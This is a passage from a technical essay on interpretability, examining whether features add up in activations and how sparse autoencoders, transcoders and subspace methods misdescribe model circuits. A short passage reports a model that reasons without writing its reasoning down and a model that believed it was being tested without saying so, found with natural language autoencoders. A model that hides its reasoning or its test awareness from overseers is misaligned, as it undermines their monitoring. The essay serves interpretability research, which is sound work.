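Some of the evidence survives this criticism. As a control, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that a narrow category's words were no longer a subset of the broader category's. The right angles remained in the real model but disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words. Sibling categories such as birds and mammals also had similar vectors in the real model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. This similarity matters more to the additive assumption than the right angles do, because it means the siblings' vectors have a part in common.

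But a common part need not have a function. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that how often two words appear near each other falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. Vectors they computed from this rule alone passed Park and colleagues' test about as well as Gemma's. The main components of the computed vectors separated animals from plants first and then birds from fish. The same pattern appeared in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in text. Word2vec has no circuits that look up facts about elephants, so the geometry cannot be evidence that such circuits exist.

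All of this concerns the output end of the model, but circuits that recall facts work further inside. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extended the work on hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart, it found that a linear transformation can predict the broader concept's representation from the narrower one's.

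The best recent evidence on attributes comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026). They took activations from two of Meta's Llama models and built 32 attribute axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. They then projected 360 words onto each axis and compared the results with human ratings of those words. The correlation was above 0.3 for every attribute and above 0.8 for the strongest. The axes also overlap heavily. If they were perpendicular, three components would explain about 9% of their variance, but the top three explained more than 45% in the model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in the one with 70 billion.

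So words in these models have readable attribute values, like the animals in Bushnaq's example. But the correlations measure how well an axis ranks the words, not how much of a word's vector the axes make up, so a word's softness could be readable even if its vector were almost entirely name tag.

### Circuits that read both levels

The direct test would be to compare the read directions of concept circuits and attribute circuits in one layer. No published study seems to have done this, though several have come close.

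Kozlowski and Boutyline also steered the model by adding an attribute axis to the activation wherever a word such as "piano" appeared in the prompt. They then asked the model whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". Pushing the word towards "beautiful" also made "soft" more likely, and across all pairs of attributes the size of this spillover correlated with the cosine similarity of the axes. Some later part of the model therefore depends on these directions, which suggests that attribute readers exist. The experiment doesn't show that other circuits at the same layer read "piano" as a whole.

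Single neurons give a weaker hint. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists a neuron in layer 14 whose activity perfectly separated examples about size from the others. But the neuron's description mentions words like "largest" and "biggest", so it may respond to talk about size rather than to how big an elephant is.

Two other results suggest more orderly sharing than Bushnaq expected. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama calculates with cyclic concepts such as months. For each variable in the calculation, such as the answer, it located the subspace that holds that variable in each of several tasks. Around layers 16 to 20, the answer subspaces from different tasks overlapped far more than random subspaces would, so circuits for related tasks seem to use common directions.

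*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. It reports that attention heads in one layer use subspaces that do not overlap when they move information from the previous token. The additive assumption requires the components that read the activations to divide the space in this way. Still, this is one behaviour in one small model, and neither study compared a concept with its attributes.

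The unembedding is the only place in a language model where the read directions are clearly labelled, since each token has a vector that reads the final activation. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 of these vectors in 2,048 dimensions. If we scale them to length one and count every reading as a feature, the sum of each reading times its vector is roughly 256,000/2,048 = 125 times the activation, provided that the vectors are spread evenly. The features really do fail to add up to the activation here, but this failure is rather uninformative because researchers normally treat these readings as the model's outputs. The vectors also correspond only to tokens. The vector for "mammal" gives the score for the word "mammal" as a continuation, and none of the readings uses Park and colleagues' vector for the whole category.

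### A diagnostic procedure

A researcher with access to a model's weights could test Bushnaq's guess in four steps. The animal model shows what the researcher should find at each step if the guess is right, but each result could have other causes, which the researcher would need to rule out.

The researcher needs to collect the read directions of some circuits that should depend on a whole concept and some that should depend on an attribute. In the four-dimensional example, these are the animal readers and the attribute readers. In a real model, a neuron's read direction is its list of input weights. An attention head reads three subspaces, one each for its queries, keys and values, and each has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. To find the heads that read a known variable, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) projected each head's query weights onto the subspace that holds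 the variable and measured the length of the result. The same calculation works for value weights.

Researchers should choose the circuits by what they do, before looking at their directions. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, so a search for one that happens to lean towards "size" will probably succeed. Correlated data can also mislead, because a circuit that responds to elephants may only be reading greyness. Text about white elephants or elephant figurines helps to separate elephants from their usual colour and size. Researchers should also ablate the reading to check whether the model uses it.

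If no circuit is available for a concept, a direction estimated from activations can be used instead, but the activations should come from many different sentences. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about, for example, perception or feelings. Changing the prompt moved each word's vector differently. The most common direction of movement explained only 7 to 15% of the variance, so subtracting one average shift would not correct for the prompt.

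**Compute inner products.** The elephant reader's dot product with each attribute reader is ½, and the squares of these four products add up to 1, which means that the elephant reader lies entirely within the space that the attribute readers span. The sum is what counts, since no single product stands out in fifty dimensions. (If the attribute readers are not perpendicular, one projects the elephant reader onto their span and takes the squared length.)

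The baseline is the share that superposition would produce by chance. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ independent directions capture on average $k/d$ of a random direction's squared length, so fifty attribute readers in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, would capture about 6.5%. Bushnaq's original model predicts 100%, and the variant with name tags predicts 50% for circuits that read the whole direction. The group of attribute readers has to stay small, because 768 independent readers would capture 100% of any direction.

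For attention heads, a suitable measure is the projection kernel, which Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. It matches up the closest directions in two subspaces and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between them. For two heads of GPT-2 Small, the score can range from 0 to 64, and random subspaces would score about 64 × 64/768 ≈ 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared what earlier heads write with what later heads read, but the measure can also compare what two heads in the same layer read. Some overlap within a layer is unavoidable, because its twelve heads have 36 read subspaces, which would need 2,304 dimensions to stay separate, and the model has only 768. A score is therefore evidence only if it is well above the random baseline and the heads were chosen in advance.

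Inner products also don't depend on which activations occur in practice. In the small example, the size and wildness readers are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of ⅓ if text mentions the four animals equally often. Correlations are therefore worth computing too, and reporting separately. Whitening the space first would merge the two measures, but it would have the side effects that Golechha and colleagues described.

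**Compare readings with SAE coefficients.** Suppose an SAE has learned the sparsest description of the small example. The size reader and the SAE's entry for size then give these values:

| Input | Size reader | SAE coefficient for size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Rabbit, parrot or fox | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| Large house | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two match on houses and differ on animals, and the SAE's animal coefficients predict the difference exactly. In a real model, regressing the difference on the other coefficients would test for this pattern.

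A badly trained SAE also produces differences, but projecting its reconstruction onto the read direction can identify this case. If the result does not match the reading from the original activation, the SAE has lost information about size. In the table the two match, because the SAE's elephant vector includes the elephant's size.

Superposition adds noise to each reading. In 768 dimensions, each active vector disturbs a reading by about 0.04 times that vector's coefficient. About 42 vectors are active at a time in Leask and colleagues' SAE, so together they would disturb a reading by around 0.23 times a typical coefficient. This noise mostly averages out over many sentences about elephants, unlike the differences in the table.

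As with Einstein, an SAE may merge size into "elephant" even in a model whose circuits read only attributes. This would produce the same table and is harder to exclude, so the comparison is weak evidence unless the researcher has already found a circuit that reads the whole elephant direction.

The other cause is echo features, a term from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024). Suppose an attention layer copies information about the previous word into the current word's activation, along new directions. An SAE would then find two vectors for toxic content, one for the current word and one for the previous word, whereas a probe trained on whole passages might read the sum of both. The probe's output would differ from either coefficient even though the activation is an ordinary sum. Using the circuit's own read direction instead of a trained probe avoids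 part of this problem, and adding the two echoes' coefficients may resolve the rest.

**One sign that a model breaks the assumption is many small edges with a large sum.** For each reader, one can list the contributions of all dictionary elements and count how many it takes to reach, say, 90% of the reading. Interference also produces many small edges, but they largely cancel. With a sparse dictionary, the graph for a single sentence looks simple, so one has to pool the edges over many inputs.

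A badly trained SAE can again be the cause. If it has not learned the direction that a circuit reads, the circuit will have many weak edges, but their sum will be less than the value the circuit actually reads. A very large dictionary may also have split "elephant" into dozens of narrower entries, which multiplies the edges of a simple circuit.

Some circuits have many edges because they really combine many features. For example, a circuit that responds equally to any of the four animals has read direction $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and an edge of ½ from each animal. A researcher can distinguish it from the size reader, which also has four edges, by redrawing the graph with the attributes as nodes. The reader that looked simple then looks complicated and vice versa, as in the earlier table, but the any-animal reader still has four edges.

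This exchange would be the clearest sign that Bushnaq is right about a layer, especially if it occurred for many concepts whose readers also lie mostly within the span of the attribute readers. If the concept readers instead stay close to the 6.5% baseline, the model identifies its animals by name tags, and an ordinary dictionary of name tags and attributes could describe that layer.

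## What goes wrong with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how it shows

An SAE may not find a layer's features even when they do add up to the layer's activations, because its training uses no information about the circuits that take those activations as input.

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the low results to zero, which leaves the coefficients $h_j$. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary vectors $d_j$ together. In the classic version, with the $d_j$ held at length one, it minimises

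$$\Big\| a(x) - \sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j \Big\|^2 + \alpha \sum_j |h_j(x)|$$

on average over many inputs. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part makes coefficients costly, and the number $\alpha$ sets how costly. Newer SAEs often have a hard limit instead: a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

Every quantity in this formula comes from a single layer. If someone deleted the size reader from the four-animal model, or added a hundred more circuits that read size, the activations would stay the same and so would the dictionary.

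The choice of training text, however, can change the dictionary completely. Suppose an SAE has room for only four vectors and, to keep the arithmetic simple, allows negative coefficients. A fraction $p$ of its training text mentions one animal, and the rest mentions things with a single attribute, such as the large house. As before, the sparsity penalty for an input is 1 with the dictionary that suits it and 2 with the other. The average penalty is $2-p$ for the animal dictionary and $1+p$ for the attribute dictionary, so the animal dictionary's is lower when $p$ is above ½. Two SAEs trained on the same model would therefore learn animals if the text came from a zoo's website and attributes if it came from property listings.

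What a real SAE learns also depends on its training data. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good dictionary entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai built a general argument on this in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a 2025 post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research. The post distinguishes "features of the activations", which give the shortest description of a layer's statistics, from "features of the model", which are the variables the model's computations use. One way to look for features of the model is to find the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network. The post argues that any method that decomposes one layer in isolation is likely to return features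 of the activations.

The argument holds even if the additive assumption is true. In most of the post's examples, the model has a good dictionary, but the SAE learns a different one.

Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, all the points $(x, y)$ lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE can use fewer coefficients by describing the curve, for example with one dictionary entry per stretch. These entries accurately describe the data, but none of them is a variable of the network. Chughtai and Bushnaq expected such cases to be everywhere, because no finite network can use all the regularities in its training data, and the unused ones still appear in its activations.

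Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automatic labelling produced plausible explanations for the SAEs' entries, even though the models had learned nothing (cited in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*).

In a second example, the model does use a curve but divides it up differently from the SAE. The curve runs through ten dimensions, and an SAE with 500 entries covers it in short segments. (SAEs trained on the first layer's input in GPT-2 Small do find a set of entries like this for a token's position in the text.) The model has only 100 directions for the curve, spaced coarsely in most places and finely where later layers need precision. If the SAE spreads its entries evenly and the model has 60 of its directions on one tenth of the curve, the SAE has 50 entries there, which is too few. On the rest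 of the curve, the SAE has 450 entries and the model has 40 directions. Making the SAE wider or narrower would not fix both mismatches, and the activations don't show which part of the curve matters.

The best-known example is again coloured shapes, this time blue and red squares and circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four entries will learn the four combinations. If colour and shape have perpendicular vectors of length one, the classic penalty is 2 for the separate description and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for the composed one, and changing $\alpha$ doesn't change which is smaller.

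Sparsity does not always favour composed features. In the discussion under the post, one of its authors described a larger case in which $k$ features from each of two families are active at once. A composed dictionary needs an entry for every pair, so $k^2$ entries are active, compared with $2k$ for the separate dictionary. The composed dictionary is sparser for $k=1$, the two tie at $k=2$, and the separate one is sparser for $k=3$, with 6 active entries against 9. But the count only determines which kind of feature the SAE learns, and the model might use the other kind in either case.

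The last example is a layer that computes $x^2$ with ten neurons. Each neuron outputs zero below some threshold and rises linearly above it, and the next layer reads one weighted sum of the ten. Three neurons are enough to show the idea. For $x$ between 0 and 3, let the neurons output $x$, $x-1$ and $x-2$, or zero where these are negative. The weights $(1, 2, 2)$ then give the right answer at every whole number. For example, at $x=3$ the neurons output $(3, 2, 1)$, and $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. Later layers read only the direction $(1,2,2)$, but the activations also vary along the two directions perpendicular to it, and nothing in the activations sets $(1,2,2)$ apart.

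With three neurons, you can solve the problem by looking at the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore scaled the example up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so every neuron takes part in about twenty functions. Each function fills a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters. An SAE trained on this layer would find many directions that each seem to relate to some task and interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

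A vision result from 2019 may be a real case of a direction that nothing reads. Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature across those neurons for later layers to recover, and the result became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

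### Can one live with the wrong features?

Several readers of the post accepted the examples but not the conclusion. One suggested that steering is enough to identify the unused features, since one can change a feature inside the model and see whether the output changes. The test works for the three-neuron layer, where pushing along a direction perpendicular to $(1,2,2)$ would not change the output. The test also scales. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, in preliminary work, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

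Steering fails to expose the composed feature in the coloured shapes example. Adding the "red square" vector raises the readings for red and square by 1 each, so the model behaves as if it had seen a red square, and the feature passes the test even though no circuit reads it. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side of the discussion also argued that nobody knows what the ideal effect of steering a feature would be, so the test can't distinguish a true feature from a vector close to one. Steering also only tests features that the SAE has already proposed, so it can't reveal that size is missing from the dictionary.

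Another reader argued that the choice of description makes no difference to the graph. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so their combined influence on a later circuit equals the influence of "red". This is correct, but the reply in defense of the post was that the same holds for single neurons, which reproduce the activation perfectly. The SAE was supposed to take over the task of working out the model's variables from what later layers do with the neurons.

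The composed dictionary also makes the circuit graph larger. With ten colours and ten shapes, and one circuit reading each, the separate dictionary gives a graph of 20 edges. The composed dictionary has 100 entries, one for each pair of colour and shape, and each circuit has an edge from ten of them, for a total of 200 edges. If the training data never contained a green hexagon, the composed dictionary has no entry for it, even though the circuits for green and for hexagons would respond as usual.

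More fundamentally, the same reader argued that a readable description might be all anyone needs. Knowing that a model represents red and square, but not how it combines them, is very different from not knowing which concepts it represents at all. The reader would happily give up the exact structure for a complete list of concepts, but doubted that SAEs provide even that.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in this direction. For years its main aim was to explain networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work that can help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.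 He also gives reasons unrelated to dictionaries. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less than it used to. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and others.

The natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), is one of the tools that produce text. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the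 model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

A text description avoids the double counting in the animal example. It can mention both an elephant and its large size because its words don't have to stand for vectors that add up. But the reward still measures only how well the activation is reconstructed, so a description could mention a regularity that no circuit uses, just as an SAE's entries can. It also doesn't show which circuits read which parts of the activation. These limits matter to someone who wants to draw the circuit behind a model's suspicion that it is being tested, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the model has that suspicion.

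### Repairs

SAEs may go wrong because they use no information about the rest of the network. Researchers have proposed several ways to add this information, but most of these methods still assume that features add up to the activations.

| Method | What it learns to reproduce | Dictionary | What must be a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | the model's final output | one per layer | the part of the activation that affects the output |
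| Transcoder | a layer's output, given its input | one per layer | the layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the outputs of a layer and later ones | one per layer, with write vectors for each later layer | each layer's output |
| Crosscoder | activations at several layers | one shared by all of them | the activation at every layer |
| Attribution-based dictionary | the activation, with few entries that affect the output | one per layer | the activation |

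An *end-to-end SAE* is trained on how the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything that has no effect on the output. For the three neurons that compute $x^2$, a single entry with the coefficient $x^2$ is enough. But every dictionary that reproduces the activation exactly also reproduces the output exactly, so sparsity still determines which of those dictionaries the SAE learns. It therefore learns composed entries for the coloured shapes, and the size entry stays at zero on a sentence about an elephant.

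*Attribution-based dictionary learning* penalizes an entry's estimated effect on the output instead of its coefficient. It estimates the effect from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. Gradients contain the missing information. In the three-neuron example, the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons is $(1,2,2)$ on every input, and a commenter on the post used gradients to recover the right direction in a similar toy network. Nobody in that discussion knew of an attempt on larger models, and a researcher who had tried to make similar quantities sparse found them brittle. Even if the training worked, each activation would still have to be a weighted sum of entries from one dictionary, and in the animal model no such sum has coefficients that match both kinds of reader.

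A *crosscoder* computes one list of coefficients from several layers and gives each entry a separate vector for each layer. A feature that persists through ten layers then appears once instead of ten times. However, the coefficients must reproduce the activation at every layer, so a crosscoder relies on the additive assumption at each of them.

### Why a transcoder escapes part of the problem

A transcoder's entry has two vectors. It projects the layer's input onto a read direction $r_j$, passes the result through a threshold to get the coefficient, and multiplies the coefficient by a write direction $d_j$. Training compares the sum of the written vectors with the layer's true output $y$:

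$$y(x) \approx \sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad h_j(x) = \sigma\big(r_j \cdot a(x) + b_j\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets low values to zero and $b_j$ is a constant. Training does not require the read directions, weighted by the coefficients, to add up to the input $a(x)$.

Suppose the elephant reader and the size reader of the four-animal model are in the same layer. The elephant reader writes a vector $m$ for "afraid of mice", and the size reader writes a perpendicular vector $c$ for "hard to fit in a car", both of length one. On a sentence about an elephant, the layer's output is $m + \tfrac12 c$. A transcoder can have one entry that reads the elephant direction and writes $m$, and another that reads size and writes $c$. Their coefficients are 1 and ½, the same values that the two circuits read, and the output is correct. An SAE that scaled the same read directions by these coefficients and added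 them would get $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ instead of the activation $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The overlap between the read directions does not harm the transcoder, because it adds up what the circuits write, as the layer itself does.

A transcoder can describe both circuits correctly, which an SAE cannot, but training for sparsity may still lead it to a different description. A single entry that reads the elephant direction and writes $m + \tfrac12 c$ gives the same output as two separate entries, with one active entry instead of two. Its classic penalty is about 1.12, compared with 1.5 for the separate entries. Training therefore tends to merge the size circuit into the entries for animals when the text contains enough elephants.

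Transcoders can also still learn features that reflect regularities in the data rather than the layer's computation. One commenter imagined a layer that only rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data happen to lie on a curve. A transcoder would learn segments of the curve on the input side and rotated segments on the output side, even though the layer applies the same rotation to every point. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side agreed, and acknowledged that ordinary transcoders and crosscoders have both this problem and the problem of composed features, as SAEs do. They also expected an ordinary transcoder to struggle with $x^2$. Each entry can bend only once, so a transcoder needs about as many entries as the layer needs neurons.

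A *cross-layer transcoder* lets each entry write to its own layer and all later ones, which shortens graphs where a value passes through many layers unchanged. The entries still have separate read and write directions, so cross-layer transcoders keep the advantage over SAEs. They also keep the tendency towards merging. Methods that split the weights also pair read directions with write directions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have compared their method with transcoders.

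Cammarata would drop the learned dictionary. From early audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4%. A neuron's read and write directions are part of the model itself, so if these estimates hold up, researchers would have thousands of labelled neurons to compare. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the work an important update but warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% that a 2023 OpenAI project found, because the two figures measure different things. Legible neurons would not make the features in the activation vector add up, because neurons, like other circuits, can read overlapping directions.

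### Splitting and absorption

Someone who trains an SAE or transcoder sees this only indirectly, through familiar problems, most of which have more than one possible cause.

The best-known problem is feature splitting. A small SAE has an entry for cats, and a larger one instead has separate entries for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures splitting with a spelling task. A probe picks the entry that best detects words starting with a given letter, then adds more entries. If these raise the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by more than 0.03, the letter counts as split. Splitting is weak evidence about the model, because a wider dictionary can always use fewer coefficients by making its entries more specific, whether the model's circuits use the general features or the specific ones.

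*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, illustrates absorption with an entry for "starts with S" that responds to 95% of the words it should and misses the rest. The missed words have their own entries, which have absorbed the information about the first letter. This happens wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the vector for a pig is the sum of a mammal part and a perpendicular pig part, both of length one. Using an entry for each part gives a sparsity penalty of 2. Using a single entry for the whole pig reduces the penalty to 1.41, and the mammal entry can stay inactive, so it becomes an entry for mammals except pigs.

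The size entry that stays at zero on elephant sentences is also a case of absorption, but unlike the pig case, no training method can fix it. For the pig, a correct dictionary exists, with the mammal part and the pig part both at 1, and a better training method could find it. For the elephant, setting the size entry to its true value of ½ leaves $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to explain, and an elephant entry at its true value of 1 overshoots that.

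Entries in larger dictionaries seem to be less reliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how reliably an entry responds to texts similar to those that activate it, using SAEs for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. SAEs with about 65,000 entries scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on average, and those with about a million scored between 0.85 and 0.87. The drop remains after controlling for how often entries are active. Absorption would produce such gaps, but so would entries that are too narrow.

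### Different dictionaries from different seeds

An SAE starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than classic SAEs did. The shared fraction also varies with the setting. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it ranges from about 6% to about 71% under standard training.

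To find which entries are unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time. They counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few entries were near this average. Many reappeared in almost all the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

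The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their automatic labels mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Removing unstable entries also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one to even out the difference in activity.

The individual unstable vectors changed from one seed to the next, but they stayed in the same region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the seed often determines which of several sets of directions is used for one region, as one would expect if the region has no uniquely best dictionary. The region is not small. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the vectors spread over, is 59 to 65% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for the stable vectors.

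Seed dependence is not a valid test of the additive assumption. In the small example, an SAE with four vectors learns animals from some seeds and attributes from others only if $p$ is close to ½. If nine tenths of the text is about animals, the animal dictionary has a loss of 1.1 and the attribute dictionary 1.9, so training that reaches the minimum learns animals from every seed, even though the model still has the size reader.

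The same caution applies to methods that make dictionaries more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse coefficients on each input, and gets more consistent dictionaries for language and vision models. *Aligned Training* (2026) keeps the encoder but requires the dot product of each entry's read direction and dictionary vector to be exactly 1. With eight entries in four dimensions, these products add up to 8, but raw readings would need a total of 4, so the encoder must silence some entries. The dictionary becomes more stable because the encoder can keep only one of "elephant" and "size" on each input, but the model's circuits read both.

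More training data also makes entries more reproducible, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares four kinds of SAE on three language models. The usual measures of how well an SAE functions change differently as data increases, so a good score on them does not guarantee that another run would find the same entries. Some conclusions can be stable even when the dictionary is not. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, the best-matching entries from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the number of entries needed to account for most of a physical effect stayed stable across separately trained networks.

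### Poor reconstruction and many weak edges

SAEs also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model typically made it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit graph needs SAEs at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. Researchers often add the lost information to the graph as an "error node", but an edge from this node explains nothing because the node combines everything the SAE missed.

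The remaining symptom is a circuit with many weak edges. Composed features can also cause this, as can the unused directions around a computation like $x^2$, but it is still the symptom to watch for because it can persist when all the others are absent. In the small example, an SAE with four vectors that has learned the four animals reproduces every activation exactly. If most of the text is about animals, it learns the same four vectors from every seed, and each has an obvious label. This SAE would do well on every test in common use, but the size reader would still have four edges of ½.

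## Treating features as subspaces that may overlap

The size reader has four edges because each animal has its own node in the dictionary. If a researcher merges the four nodes into one called "animal", the size reader has a single edge again, and so does the elephant reader. However, the merged node's value is four numbers, so the researcher has to drop the assumption that features are scalars to keep the assumption that they add up.

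To define a subspace feature, one chooses $k$ perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$. The feature's value is the projection of the activation $a$ onto the span of these vectors, $Pa$, where $P = VV^{\top}$. It takes $k$ numbers to specify this value, and when $k=1$ it is a scalar reading multiplied by the feature's direction.

An edge out of such a node is a matrix instead of a number. If the weights $W$ connect the node to another subspace feature with basis $V'$ in a later layer, the edge is $V'^{\top} W V$. For two six-dimensional features, this matrix has 36 entries. If the edge leads into a circuit that reads a single direction $r$, it is a row of $k$ numbers, $r^{\top}V$.

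### When the projections add up

The values of the nodes add up to every possible activation exactly when $\sum_i P_i = I$, the identity matrix. This requires subspaces that are perpendicular to one another and fill the whole space. To see why, take a vector $x$ of length one inside node $j$'s subspace. If the projections add up, then

$$1 = x \cdot x = \sum_i x \cdot P_i x = \sum_i \|P_i x\|^2 .$$

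Node $j$ already contributes 1 to the last sum, so every other node must contribute 0.

In the four-animal example, we can split the space into a size-and-wildness plane and a greyness-and-land plane. The elephant's activation is then the sum of its components in the two planes, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0) + (0,0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

Nested subspaces fail. Suppose the graph has an "animal" node that covers all four dimensions and a "size" node inside it. For the elephant,

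$$P_{\text{animal}}\,a + P_{\text{size}}\,a = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) + (\tfrac12,0,0,0) = (1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12),$$

which counts size twice.

Projections onto two subspaces can also fail to add up to the activation when neither subspace contains the other, if the subspaces are not orthogonal. The elephant direction and the size direction have a dot product of ½, so they meet at 60°. Projecting the elephant's activation onto these two lines and adding the results gives $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ again. Oblique projections restore the sum by writing the activation as 1 times the elephant direction plus 0 times the size direction. But then the size node has the value 0 while the size reader gets ½, as happened with the sparse dictionary.

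Two larger subspaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. The singular values of $V_1^{\top}V_2$ are the cosines of these angles. For the elephant and size lines, this matrix is the single number ½, so the only principal angle is 60°. The plane of the elephant and the rabbit meets the plane of size and wildness at 0° and 90°. The first angle is 0° because the elephant minus the rabbit is $(1,1,0,0)$, which lies in both planes.

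Reporting the angles separately is better than averaging them, because the average can hide a shared direction. In the small example, the two planes share a direction and the two lines share none, but the mean cosine is ½ for both pairs. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the mean of eight cosines to compare the eight-dimensional subspaces that hold a model's answers in two languages, and checks the result against random subspaces.

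Counting dimensions is even less reliable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds up the dimensions of the separate subspaces and subtracts the dimension of the space they span together. For two subspaces, the difference is the dimension of their intersection, and the paper treats a difference of zero as proof that they are perpendicular. The difference for the elephant and size lines is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, but they meet at 60°.

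### One large node or several overlapping ones

With a single "animal" node, the small example has a simple graph. The node's value is exactly the activation, and one edge goes to the elephant reader and one to the size reader. But the edges now carry the rows $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,0,0,0)$, which are the two read directions, so the nodes and arrows alone don't show that the circuits read different things. In Bushnaq's large model, each row would have fifty entries. At the extreme, one node per layer gives back the original network, with its unexplained weight matrices as edges.

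With "elephant" and "size" as overlapping nodes, each reader has one edge of weight 1, which is correct on every input. But the nodes are no longer separate parts of the activation. Removing the size node from the elephant's activation leaves $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the elephant reading falls from 1 to ¾ even though the graph has no edge from size to the elephant reader. The result of ablating both nodes also depends on which is ablated first.

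A researcher can combine the two by including only the large node in sums and labeling "elephant" and "size" as directions inside it. This seems the most sensible choice when circuits read both, but it requires knowing which directions the circuits read, and most methods for finding subspaces don't identify them.

### Searching for a variable one already has in mind

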